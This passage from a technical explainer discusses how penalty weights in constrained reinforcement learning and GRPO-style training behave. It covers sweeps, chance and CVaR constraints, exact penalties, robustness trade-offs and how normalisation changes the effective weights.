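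The sweep may instead have missed a jump in behavior. Olukola and Rahimi's simplest environment offers two actions. One earns 1 for engagement and has a penalty of 1, and the other earns 0.6 and has no penalty. With a penalty weight w, the first scores 1 − w and the second scores 0.6, so the second is better once w exceeds 0.4. A learner that always finds the better action would choose the first at weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the second at every weight from 0.5 to 5. Someone who tested only the first three weights would wrongly conclude that the penalty has no effect.

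The level of violations helps distinguish these cases. If violations are low at every non-zero weight and high at zero, the property was easy to satisfy. If they are high at every weight, the next step is to record the penalty during training and check whether it differs between good and bad behaviour. A penalty that is the same for every policy lowers their scores without changing their ranking. Training with an extremely large weight is also a useful test, because a working penalty on avoidable violations should change the policy once the weight is large enough.

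### Reading a sweep

The weighted reward can't be used to compare weights, because its definition changes with the weight. A policy with a return of 10 and a constraint cost of 5 scores 9.5 at w = 0.1 and −40 at w = 10. Return and violations therefore need separate plots against the weight, with w = 0 as a baseline.

Every policy should also be tested in the same way. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) compared training methods in Craftax, a survival game where an agent can gain points by killing harmless animals. Some of their agents trained in episodes that ended after a violation, which limits the count. They tested all agents in episodes that continued after a violation, and counted every one. Using the game's own records would have understated the harm, because they include only the first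 kill of each type of creature in an episode.

Averages may still leave out an important difference. In the same experiment, training agents with five different weights produced about the same curve of average return against average violations as three other training methods. Singh and colleagues found a clear difference only in the worst tenth of episodes. At similar average returns, the agents trained with different weights committed 2.20 violations in those episodes, compared with 1.04 for agents trained to stay within a limit in each episode.

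For each weight, a plot of the individual seeds shows more than an average with an error bar. Ten runs with 20 violations each have the same average as five runs with none and five with 40, but with a limit of 25, all of the first group comply and only half of the second do. Designers often need to know the share of seeds that comply, since a deployed system usually comes from a single run.

The curve of return against constraint cost is most useful where its slope changes. In the made-up sweep below, the last column gives the return lost per unit of constraint cost avoided, relative to the row above.

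| Penalty weight w | Return | Cost | Return lost per unit of cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 120 | – |
| 0.3 | 50 | 70 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 28 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 24 | 5 |

Reducing cost from 70 to 30 loses 20 units of return, and reducing it by another 6 loses 24 more. A designer considering a limit of 25 should ask whether 30 would be safe enough and, if not, should expect to lose much more return to meet the stricter limit. Testing more weights around w = 1 would show more precisely where the trade-off steepens.

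The last column also helps check training. In an exact sweep, each entry must lie between the weights of the two rows it compares, as it does here. An entry far outside that range suggests that the learner missed the best policy or that the effective weight differed from the written one. In the Goal task, Spoor and colleagues' policies lost about 1.1 units of return per unit of cost avoided between w = 2.31 and w = 4.67. That is less than half the lower weight, which is unsurprising because they rescaled the training signals. Their weights therefore can't be read as the amount of return that one unit of cost is worth, but the measured return and cost can still be compared directly.

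## Does a heavier weight protect the worst case?

A penalty on average cost does not depend on how the cost is spread across episodes. Over 100 episodes, a policy with a cost of 1 in every episode and a policy with a cost of 100 in a single episode both lose 100w. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that the best policy under a limit on average cost can combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

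### Stricter targets

Other measures do distinguish the two policies.

| Measure | Cost of 1 in every episode | Cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Share of episodes with a cost above 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Highest cost | 1 | 100 |

The cap described earlier, on the share of episodes whose cost exceeds a limit, is called a chance constraint. It doesn't depend on how far an episode exceeds the limit, so with a limit of 10, an episode with a cost of 11 counts as much as one with a cost of 1,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes, does reflect the size of the excess.

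The strictest target is to meet the limit in every episode, or on every input in a stated set. Testing can't establish this, because a policy that fails in 1% of episodes on average still has a 37% chance of passing 100 test episodes in a row. A certificate can cover a whole set of inputs. Canopy's reward uses this idea at each decision, but training still averages that reward over the states the controller visits.

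### How large must the weight be?

Suppose that breaking a rule gains 1 unit of return per episode and incurs a cost of 1 in one episode out of 100. The average penalty is w/100, so complying scores higher only if w exceeds 100, which is a mixing weight λ above 0.99. In general, the weight has to satisfy

w > return gained per episode / (probability of the violation × its cost)

If the violation becomes ten times rarer, the weight required to remove it becomes ten times larger. No weight from 0.1 to 10, the range that Spoor and colleagues swept, would remove this violation.

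A large weight on a rare event also makes training noisy. At w = 200, the rule-breaking policy loses an average of 2 per episode, but this comes as a penalty of 200 about once in 100 episodes. If the learner updates its policy after every 100 episodes, 37% of updates are based on episodes with the extra return and no penalty. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) notes that large penalty coefficients can amplify errors in the gradient, the learner's estimate of which direction improves the policy.

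Whether any finite weight removes all violations depends on how much the first small amount of risk increases the return. For example, suppose a robot earns more by driving closer to an edge. It falls with probability p, and each fall gives a constraint reward of −1.

If a robot gains 5p in extra return by accepting a probability p of falling, its score with a penalty weight of w is 5p − wp, and any w above 5 makes p = 0 the best choice. But if the extra return is √p, the score is √p − wp, which is highest at p = 1/(4w²). A weight of 5 then gives a 1% chance of falling, and a weight of 50 gives 0.01%. No finite weight reduces the chance to zero, because the return gained per unit of risk grows without limit as the risk shrinks.

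This can't happen in the finite problems described earlier, because the attainable averages form a polygon whose steepest edge has a finite slope. If some policy avoids all cost, a weight above that slope makes only cost-free policies best. Costs can't be negative, so an average cost of zero means zero cost in every episode. The weight needed may still be enormous if the dangerous event is very rare.

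### Exact penalties

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint. An ordinary penalty often fails this test when the limit is above zero, because it keeps charging for cost that the limit allows. The alternative is to charge only for the excess:

return − w × max(0, average cost − d)

where d is the cost limit. Suppose the fast route in the earlier example, which has a cost of 10 against a limit of 5, earns 10 more return than the cost-free slow route. With an ordinary penalty, the best policy always takes the fast route if w is below 1 and always takes the slow one if w is above 1. With a charge on the excess, every w above 1 gives the constrained answer, which is to take the fast route half the time.

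The threshold of 1 here is the Lagrange multiplier. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, describe the same condition for P3O, an exact-penalty algorithm. P3O's solution matches that of the constrained problem if the weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. They add that the designer can't use this condition to calculate the weight before training, because the multiplier isn't yet known.

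Squaring the excess makes the penalty inexact. In the route example, the best average cost becomes 5 + 1/(2w), which is 5.5 at w = 1 and 5.05 at w = 10, so it stays above the limit of 5 at any finite weight. A squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a small enough excess always adds more return than penalty.

The formula above uses average cost, so with a limit of 1, even this exact penalty would allow a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100.

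### Penalising the episodes that exceed the limit

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) instead apply the penalty to individual episodes. An episode whose total cost stays within d receives no penalty. Once the running total passes d, the learner loses w times the total cost so far, then w times any further cost.

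The policy also has to observe the running total, because a robot that has used 4 units of a budget of 5 should take fewer risks than one that has used none, even if both are in the same place.

With this penalty, Jiang and colleagues calculate a weight that guarantees a chance constraint. Let R_free be the highest expected return with no limit, and R_safe the highest among policies that stay within d in every episode. The argument takes four steps:

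1. The best always-safe policy never incurs the penalty, so it scores R_safe. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as much.
2. That policy's return, before the penalty, is at most R_free.
3. Its average penalty is therefore at most R_free − R_safe.
4. Each episode over the limit incurs a penalty of more than w × d, so the probability of such an episode is at most (R_free − R_safe) / (w × d).

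To keep this probability at or below α, it is enough that

w ≥ (R_free − R_safe) / (α × d)

If R_free is 100, R_safe is 80 and d is 5, a weight of 80 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes exceed the limit, and a weight of 400 lowers that bound to 1%. As α approaches zero, the formula's weight grows without bound. Jiang and colleagues satisfy the constraint in every episode by setting the weight to infinity.

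A similar bound applies to average cost, with φ in place of α × d. Here φ is the limit minus the most that within-limit episodes can contribute to the average. If that maximum is 3 and the limit is 5, φ is 2 and a weight of 10 is enough. But if some policy's cost exactly equals the limit in every episode, φ is zero and the theorem gives no finite weight.

These weights are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary. Calculating them also requires R_free and R_safe, and finding R_safe means solving the strictest version of the problem first.

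Other forms of penalty match particular constraints more closely. If every episode over the limit receives the same fixed penalty, the best policy also has the highest return among policies whose violation probability is at most some α. If the penalty is proportional to the excess over d, the same is true for a limit β on the expected excess. Both α and β shrink towards zero as the weight grows, but the designer can set them only through the weight. There may be no weight that makes α exactly 5%, just as no weight made the middle policy best in the earlier example of three policies.

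Jiang and colleagues call the limit on expected excess a CVaR constraint, but it isn't the average of the worst few per cent. The two are related, because the average cost of the worst share α of episodes is at most

d + expected excess / α

With a limit of 5 and an expected excess of 0.1, the worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of at most 7.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments include an 8-by-8 grid where a short route to the goal passes through pits. Fixed weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 gave almost the same behaviour as no penalty. They acknowledge that the weight may still need tuning for each environment.

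### A sufficient weight without noise

Ni and colleagues derive bounds that are easier to use, for systems in which an action always has the same effect. In their test, three simulated agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. An episode ends when they succeed, collide or run out of time. The agents earn a reward A for success and lose w for a collision. In one version of the task, they also lose a small amount m for each move.

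If a safe policy can always succeed in at most τ moves, it earns at least A − mτ, which is positive when m is less than A/τ. An episode with a collision earns at most A − w, even if the agents reach the landmarks at the same moment, which is negative when w exceeds A. When both conditions hold, every episode with a collision scores lower than the safe policy.

The required weight is modest because the system has no noise. From a given starting position, a fixed plan either leads to a collision or doesn't, so the weight doesn't have to be large enough to compensate for a small chance of collision. If the agents occasionally slipped, a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision could score higher than a slower, safer plan at the same weight. Ni and colleagues leave systems with random disturbances to future work.

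They tested the bounds with A = 10. For the version that minimises the number of moves, they chose w = 10.5 and compared it with 1.05 and 105. Discounting later rewards raised the bound for the version that minimises time, so they chose 12.5 and compared it with 1.25 and 125. In both versions, a tenth of the chosen weight led to more collisions. Ten times the chosen weight prevented collisions, but it led to more moves in one version and slower, less reliable coverage of the landmarks in the other.

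The theorem sets no upper limit on w, so exact optimisation would have given the same policy at 10.5 and 105. The worse performance at the heavier weight must therefore come from training. Ni and colleagues used only three random seeds, but their result supports setting the weight just above a known bound instead of making it as large as possible.

### Large stakes can outbid a fixed weight

A fixed weight can also fail because the task reward is unusually large. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document that someone urgently needs but that contains sensitive information. Each situation has task stakes u_T, such as the urgency, and conduct stakes u_C, such as the sensitivity.

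In their fixed linear rule, the agent completes the task with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(a × u_T − b × u_C)))

where a and b are the same in every situation. The ratio b/a is the penalty weight w, and the agent is more likely than not to complete the task when u_T exceeds w × u_C.

If a is positive, the probability that the agent completes the task approaches 1 as the task stakes grow, even in situations where people never approve of completing it. If a is zero, the agent ignores the task stakes and its probability of completing a task never exceeds one half, so it gives up value wherever completing the task is usually right.

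Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with 144 situations in which both kinds of stakes range from 0.25 to 3. People never approve of the task when the conduct stakes are 2 or more. Below that, they approve more often as the task stakes rise relative to the conduct stakes. The best-fitting values are a = 2.18 and b = 2.98, so w is about 1.37 and λ about 0.58. With conduct stakes of 2.5, the agent usually breaks the rule once the task stakes exceed 3.4. With conduct stakes of 2 and task stakes of 3, both within the original range, the formula gives a 64% chance that the agent breaks the rule.

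If the stakes have a known maximum, a large enough weight can prevent every violation. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher score. The forbidden situations have task stakes of at most 3 and conduct stakes of at least 2, so a weight just above 1.5 rules out every violation. The same weight makes the agent refuse when the task stakes are 2.5 and the conduct stakes are 1.75, although people approve of completing that task 82% of the time. This happens because the weight must be high enough for the forbidden case where task stakes are largest relative to conduct stakes, and the same weight applies to every permitted case.

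Brennan and colleagues measure the lost value by how fast a population of copies of the agent grows. Their model makes three assumptions:

- Situations, and the action rewarded in each one, occur independently and with fixed frequencies.
- In each generation, all copies face the same situation and the same rewarded action. Copies that choose it reproduce, and the others leave no successors.
- The population is large enough for the share of copies choosing each action to be exact.

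Under these assumptions, a population grows fastest if the share of copies choosing each action matches how often people reward it. The best fixed linear rule falls behind this ideal by about 7% per generation. The size of this loss depends on the three assumptions, but the outbidding result does not, because it follows directly from the formula.

Brennan and colleagues' alternative is an agent that keeps a separate record of how often people reward the task in each situation. After 20,000 generations, it falls behind the ideal by only about 0.5% per generation, and higher task stakes don't make it more likely to break a rule it has learned. It still breaks rules occasionally. If the agent starts with no preference between the two actions, they expect about 4.5 violations over 139 encounters with a forbidden situation. Later training that rewards only the task can also undo what the agent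 has learned.

An absolute prohibition prevents all these violations, but it also forbids the action when people approve of it. If they approve 5% of the time, a population that never takes the action dies out after 20 encounters on average. This result depends on the assumption that an unrewarded copy leaves no successors. In a variant where copies that refuse a rewarded task still produce half as many successors as successful ones, always refusing is best as long as people reward the task no more than half the time.

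Brennan and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to every single-number reward. A reward model trained on human judgements can give the same stakes different weights in different situations.

### Return with and without an attacker

Worst-case performance can also mean performance under attack. In robust reinforcement learning, an attacker may change each of the policy's observations by up to a fixed amount. Nominal return is the return without an attacker, and worst-case return is the expected return against the most damaging attacker.

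*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) examines three methods that add a weighted robustness term to the training objective. SA-Reg penalises large changes in the policy's action probabilities when its observations change. Radial trains on a pessimistic version of the usual objective, and WocaR-RL favours actions that would still turn out well under attack.

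They prove that each of these terms helps to bound the gap between nominal and worst-case return. For SA-Reg, the gap is at most

2 × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × average change in action probabilities

where γ is the discount factor and the change is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the bound gives no useful information unless the average change is below 0.01. A small change in action probabilities is sufficient for robustness but often unnecessary, so a heavy weight on this term can restrict a policy that was already robust.

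Andam and colleagues treat the usual fixed weight as a constant Lagrange multiplier. Their RaC methods adjust this multiplier during training to meet a limit on robustness. The table compares each older method with its RaC counterpart on three simulated walking robots. The return under attack is the lowest across three families of attackers.

| Robot | Methods | Nominal return | Return under attack |
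|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL → RaC-Mono | 5,666 → 5,335 | −89 → 4,670 |
| HalfCheetah | Radial → RaC-Radial | 4,054 → 5,903 | 4,028 → 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-Reg → RaC-SA | 4,903 → 4,983 | 3,796 → 4,802 |
| Hopper | WocaR-RL → RaC-Mono | 3,317 → 2,782 | 596 → 1,157 |
| Hopper | Radial → RaC-Radial | 3,487 → 2,617 | 859 → 1,487 |
| Hopper | SA-Reg → RaC-SA | 3,555 → 2,276 | 1,129 → 1,074 |
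| Walker2d | WocaR-RL → RaC-Mono | 6,403 → 4,434 | 185 → 1,603 |
| Walker2d | Radial → RaC-Radial | 3,114 → 5,585 | 543 → 4,644 |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg → RaC-SA | 6,129 → 5,763 | 401 → 3,866 |

The nominal return lost in exchange for robustness varies widely. In HalfCheetah, RaC-Mono's nominal return was 6% lower than WocaR-RL's, but it gained almost complete protection. In Hopper, all three RaC methods lost between 16% and 36% of nominal return, and RaC-SA was no more robust than SA-Reg. In Walker2d, RaC-Radial had higher nominal and worst-case returns than Radial, so Radial had not reached the best available trade-off.

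Adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL is closer to raising a weight from zero. In Walker2d, it reduced nominal return by 25% and raised return under attack from 185 to 4,444. Both changes were smaller in Hopper, where nominal return fell by 5% and return under attack rose from 596 to 1,151.

A stricter limit didn't always help. Two of the RaC methods limit the loss under attack to a chosen share of nominal return. For RaC-Radial in HalfCheetah, return against one family of attackers was 888 with a 10% limit, 4,680 with a 20% limit and 3,769 with a 50% limit. The final policies could also exceed their limits. In Hopper, RaC-SA lost 53% of its nominal return under attack despite a 20% limit. The algorithm applies the limit to an estimate of the loss, and Andam and colleagues left part of their theoretical bound out of that estimate to make training more stable.

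Each method faced 2,328 attackers per robot, many more than in earlier studies, but a stronger attacker might exist, so these results don't guarantee worst-case performance. The returns are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of episodes, so they show typical performance against a strong attacker rather than the worst episode. Andam and colleagues report one agent per method, chosen partly for its performance under attack, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

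### When protection costs little

Protecting the worst case tends to lower the average return only slightly if the policy can detect danger and change its behaviour only then. Suppose storms occur in 1% of a delivery robot's trips, and driving slowly lowers the return from 100 to 80. If the robot can detect a storm, slowing down only in storms lowers its average return by 0.2. If it can't, it has to drive slowly on every trip, which lowers the average by 20.

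A running total of cost gives a policy similar information. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a simulated car to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. All the agents in the table observed the remaining budget. Some had a limit on average cost, and others on the expected excess over the budget. The training algorithm adjusted the penalty weight in both cases, so the main difference is what the penalty measured.

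| Budgets in training | Limit on | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| 0 to 30 | Expected excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| 25 only | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| 25 only | Expected excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

For agents trained on a range of budgets, limiting the excess lowered the return by 2% and cut the share of episodes over the limit by about three-quarters. The reported figures also imply that the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of at most 31, compared with at least 46 when the limit applied to average cost. For agents trained on one budget, nearly eliminating violations lowered the return by 18%. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that varying the budget helped the learner explore, which offset some of the return lost to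 the stricter limit.

Protecting the worst case also sacrifices little return when a fast or productive policy can comply from the start. In most of the speed-limited running tasks, changing the cost budget hardly affected the return of Moghimi and Ávila Pires' agent. In Ant, the agent earned at least as much return as the competing methods while incurring almost no constraint cost. Spoor and colleagues saw return collapse when they tightened the limit in Ant, but this result suggests that the collapse probably came largely from training rather than the speed limit itself.

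## Why can the effective weight differ from the written one?

The penalty weight w is the exchange rate between cost and task return only if the learner trains on the sum as written. Many training algorithms rescale the sum or its parts first. The effective weight is the value of w that would have the same influence in training on task return − w × cost without rescaling. It can be a hundred times the written weight, and it can change during training while the written weight stays the same.

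### Units and gradients

A weight's influence depends on the units of the rewards, as in the earlier example of a task reward multiplied by ten. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) extends this to problems with a cost limit, where multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best feasible policy unchanged, but reaching it requires a penalty weight ten times as large. The balance can also shift within a single run, because the sizes of the reward and the cost change as the learner improves.

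Their remedy rescales gradients. A gradient has a length as well as a direction, and the length measures how steeply the return or cost rises. Each update moves the network along the return gradient and against w times the cost gradient. If the return gradient has length 10 and the cost gradient has length 2, the task has five times as much influence at w = 1. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by

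β = length of return gradient / length of cost gradient

Rescaling the task and constraint gradients to length 10 means that w = 1 always gives them equal influence. In a test on a Safety Gym task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three versions trained very differently without the rescaling but nearly identically with it.

The effective weight is now w × β, which changes whenever either gradient's length changes. This can be a problem if w is fixed. Suppose a robot chooses only its speed, and going faster raises both return and cost. In plain training, the robot can settle at a moderate speed, where a little more speed would add w times as much return as cost. With rescaling, the two gradients are always equally long, so the robot speeds up until its return stops rising if w is below 1, and slows down until its cost stops falling if w is above 1. If w is 1, it stays at its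 current speed.

Real gradient estimates are noisy, so the effect should be less extreme in practice. Stooke and colleagues also designed the method for a weight that training adjusts, which can move above and below 1 until the cost reaches a set limit.

### How GRPO can cancel the weight

Language models often train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

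advantage = (answer's total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Comparing answers with each other avoids the need for a second neural network that predicts rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is about 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.1 when 1% are. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt.

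When the total includes a penalty, the same division can cancel the penalty's weight. Suppose four attempts all fail the task and one also violates the property.

| Attempt | Total reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with a violation | −w | −0.75w | −1.73 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | +0.25w | +0.58 |

The standard deviation is 0.433w, so w cancels and the advantages are the same whether w is 0.01 or 1. They would also be the same if all four attempts had succeeded at the task.

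On a second prompt, two of four attempts succeed and none violates the property. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a success has an advantage 2 higher than a failure. On the first prompt, the violation has an advantage 2.31 lower than the other attempts. One violation on the first prompt therefore counts 1.15 times as much as one success on the second, even at w = 0.01, where the written weight makes it count a hundredth as much.

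The weight still matters when the task reward varies within the group. If two attempts succeed and one of them violates the property, the violation lowers that attempt's advantage by only 0.02 at w = 0.01. The overall effective weight therefore depends on how often all attempts at a prompt get the same task reward, which changes as the model improves.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* gives a general formula. Adding the rewards and then normalising the total is equivalent to normalising each reward separately and multiplying it by

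written weight × that reward's standard deviation / standard deviation of the total

The standard deviation of the total depends on all the weights, so changing one of them rescales every term. The paper concludes that raising one weight also changes the balance between the other terms, but this doesn't happen within a single group, because the algorithm divides every term by the same number, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*. The balance changes only when training combines groups with different standard deviations, as with the two prompts above.

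### Normalising each reward separately

One solution is to normalise each reward within the group before weighting and adding them. In the example with four failures, the task reward then contributes 0 to every advantage, and the penalty contributes −1.73w for the failure that violates the constraint and +0.58w for each of the other three. At w = 0.01, these contributions are only −0.017 and +0.006, so the weight again controls the size of the penalty's effect.

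*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares the two orders in a grid where a fifth of the squares are lava. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and is penalised for each step onto lava. Adding the rewards first brought lava visits close to their minimum at a weight of 0.01. With separate normalisation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. The four-attempt example probably explains why such a small weight was enough when the rewards were added first. Early in training, many groups of eight attempts probably contained no successes, so the lava penalty had its full effect at any weight above zero.

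The researchers also ran a version in which training adjusted the weights to keep lava visits and low-battery steps at or below 1%. When they added the rewards before normalising, both rates dropped to nearly zero and stayed there, although the weights were small. When they normalised each reward separately, the rates rose towards 1%, which left the agent more freedom to reach the goal.

They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan car trajectories. The overall driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety rules with progress and comfort. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.651 and kept the car within the drivable area in 78.9% of scenes. The table gives results on real scenes for three ways of setting the weights.

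| Weights | Driving score, added first → normalised first | Stayed in drivable area, added first → normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 0.445 → 0.490 | 62.5% → 66.1% |
| Fixed, with 0.8 on drivable area | 0.463 → 0.623 | 64.3% → 76.5% |
| Adjusted to meet limits | 0.743 → 0.774 | 88.7% → 92.8% |

In the second row, the drivable-area rule had 80% of the total weight, yet compliance fell below its starting level. Progress along the route rose, although the term that included it had a weight of only 0.05. This could be the same cancellation in reverse. In scenes where all 16 sampled trajectories obey the safety rules, or all break them in the same way, only the lightly weighted term varies, and the division cancels its low weight.

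Separate normalisation improved scores in every comparison, but replacing fixed weights with limits helped more. Even with separate normalisation, both fixed-weight policies scored lower than the original model. On harder synthetic scenes, separate normalisation raised the limit-based method's score from 0.436 to 0.516. A limit-based version of PPO, an older algorithm that trains a network to predict rewards, scored 0.536 on those scenes.

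The third experiment trained models to give short answers to school mathematics problems, subject to limits on wrong answers and formatting errors.

| Model size | Correct, added first → normalised first | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% → 71.2% | 247 → 293 |
| 3 billion | 75.1% → 80.2% | 335 → 350 |
| 7 billion | 73.1% → 88.7% | 120 → 257 |

The largest model gained the most accuracy, but its answers became more than twice as long. Separate normalisation mainly restored the intended priority of correctness over brevity, so it doesn't necessarily give a better trade-off between the two.

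### What GDPO improves

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposed normalising each reward separately for a different reason. GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. For example, a group might have two answers and two yes/no rewards. If the first answer satisfies neither condition and the second satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second satisfies both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. (The paper's standard deviation divides by one less than the group size, which changes the scale slightly.) GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second, so satisfying both conditions has a stronger effect.

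As its last step, GDPO divides all the advantages by a single number calculated over the whole batch of prompts. This keeps the size of updates stable without removing the differences between prompts.

With equal weights, the method of Liu and colleagues does not distinguish the answers in their own example, although they also say that it can distinguish answers with equal totals. The example has three answers, each with a total of 1. The first two satisfy only the first condition, and the third satisfies only the second. The normalised rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first condition and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so they add up to zero for each answer.

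In tests on calling software tools, a 1.5B model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These are averages over five training runs. For a 3B model, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and formatting barely differed.

Removing the division from GRPO worked badly. The 1.5B model's accuracy was 29.3%, and none of its answers had the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward may have had too little influence without the division to magnify it.

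Liu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, their smallest model had an accuracy of 29.8% on problems from the AIME competition and exceeded the length limit on 91.5% of answers. After GRPO, these figures were 23.1% and 10.8%, and after GDPO they were 29.4% and 6.5%. On easier problems, the larger models' accuracies under the two methods were often within a percentage point of each other.

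Even with separate normalisation, halving the length weight had little effect here. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. A weight of 0.5 may also have been more than enough to make short answers worthwhile, as in the flat sweeps described earlier.

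Changing the length reward's weight had a more predictable effect when only correct answers could earn the reward. Lowering the weight then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. With equal weights, restricting the length reward to correct answers raised a 7B model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Results from other researchers are mixed. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to combine rewards for prompt following and visual preference, and both improved, by 10.5% and 3.5% respectively. Hu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on code generation with seven rewards. GDPO's average score on four benchmarks was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

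*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, includes training logs in which four variants of GDPO all failed to beat the existing method. The guide attributes this mainly to a diluted correctness signal. With five rewards at equal weights, normalisation gives correctness no more influence than any other reward. Some of the runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence about GDPO itself.

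### How separate normalisation changes the objective

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation also changes the exchange rate. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO gives each reward, on each prompt, an effective weight of

written weight / standard deviation of that reward on that prompt

The effective penalty weight, relative to the task reward, is therefore w multiplied by the task reward's standard deviation and divided by the cost's. Suppose half of 16 answers succeed and one has a violation. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24, so the effective weight is about 2w. If half of 100 answers succeed and one has a violation, it is about 5w. Group size thus affects how heavily the algorithm penalises a rare violation.

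For yes/no rewards and groups of four, Olaleye and colleagues find that the effect is small, because the standard deviation hardly varies. The effect can be much larger for graded rewards. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are almost entirely in the right language, so their language-consistency scores have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the task reward's standard deviation is 0.5, the consistency score has 50 times its written weight on that prompt, and a stray foreign word could matter as much as a wrong answer.

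*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* acknowledges that normalising the rewards separately does not exactly preserve the original objective, but recommends doing so because training is more stable. Designers therefore need to decide what their weights mean. If w is a real exchange rate, such as the fine for a collision compared with the price of a trip, dividing each reward by its spread distorts that rate. If the units are arbitrary and w only expresses rough priorities, normalised rewards may be a better basis for the weighting.

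Hu and colleagues propose a method that keeps the exchange rate between rewards within each group. It adds up the weighted rewards as GRPO does, but calculates the divisor from the correlations between the rewards, which don't depend on the rewards' units. In the example with four failures, only the penalty varies, so the divisor is 1 and the advantages, −0.75w and +0.25w, stay proportional to the weight w. Average coding scores were 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's across four model sizes. However, the divisor still varies between groups and becomes very small if two rewards are almost perfectly negatively correlated.

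Correlation between rewards can also change their effective weights. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling tasks, answers with wrong tool calls earned nothing for format or length, so the rewards tended to rise and fall together. Adding them counts their shared variation more than once. Whether this needs correcting depends on what the weights mean, since a sum of raw rewards is supposed to credit an answer twice if it earns two rewards.

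Their correction removes the correlation before applying the weights, but it can give a reward a negative effective weight. For two rewards with weights a and b, the lighter one becomes negative when the correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

Decorrelating the normalised rewards before weighting them can make an effective weight negative. With written weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format, the effective weight on format turns negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment, the correlation was about 0.98, and the effective weights became 2.94 and −2.01. The model then learned to avoid the correct format, and its format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, decorrelation raised training rewards but did not improve accuracy on new problems.

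### Rewards that saturate at different times

The effective weight can also change because the learner masters one reward before another. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weighted correctness and format equally when training a model to call tools. The correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps. The format reward stayed near zero until then and rose later.

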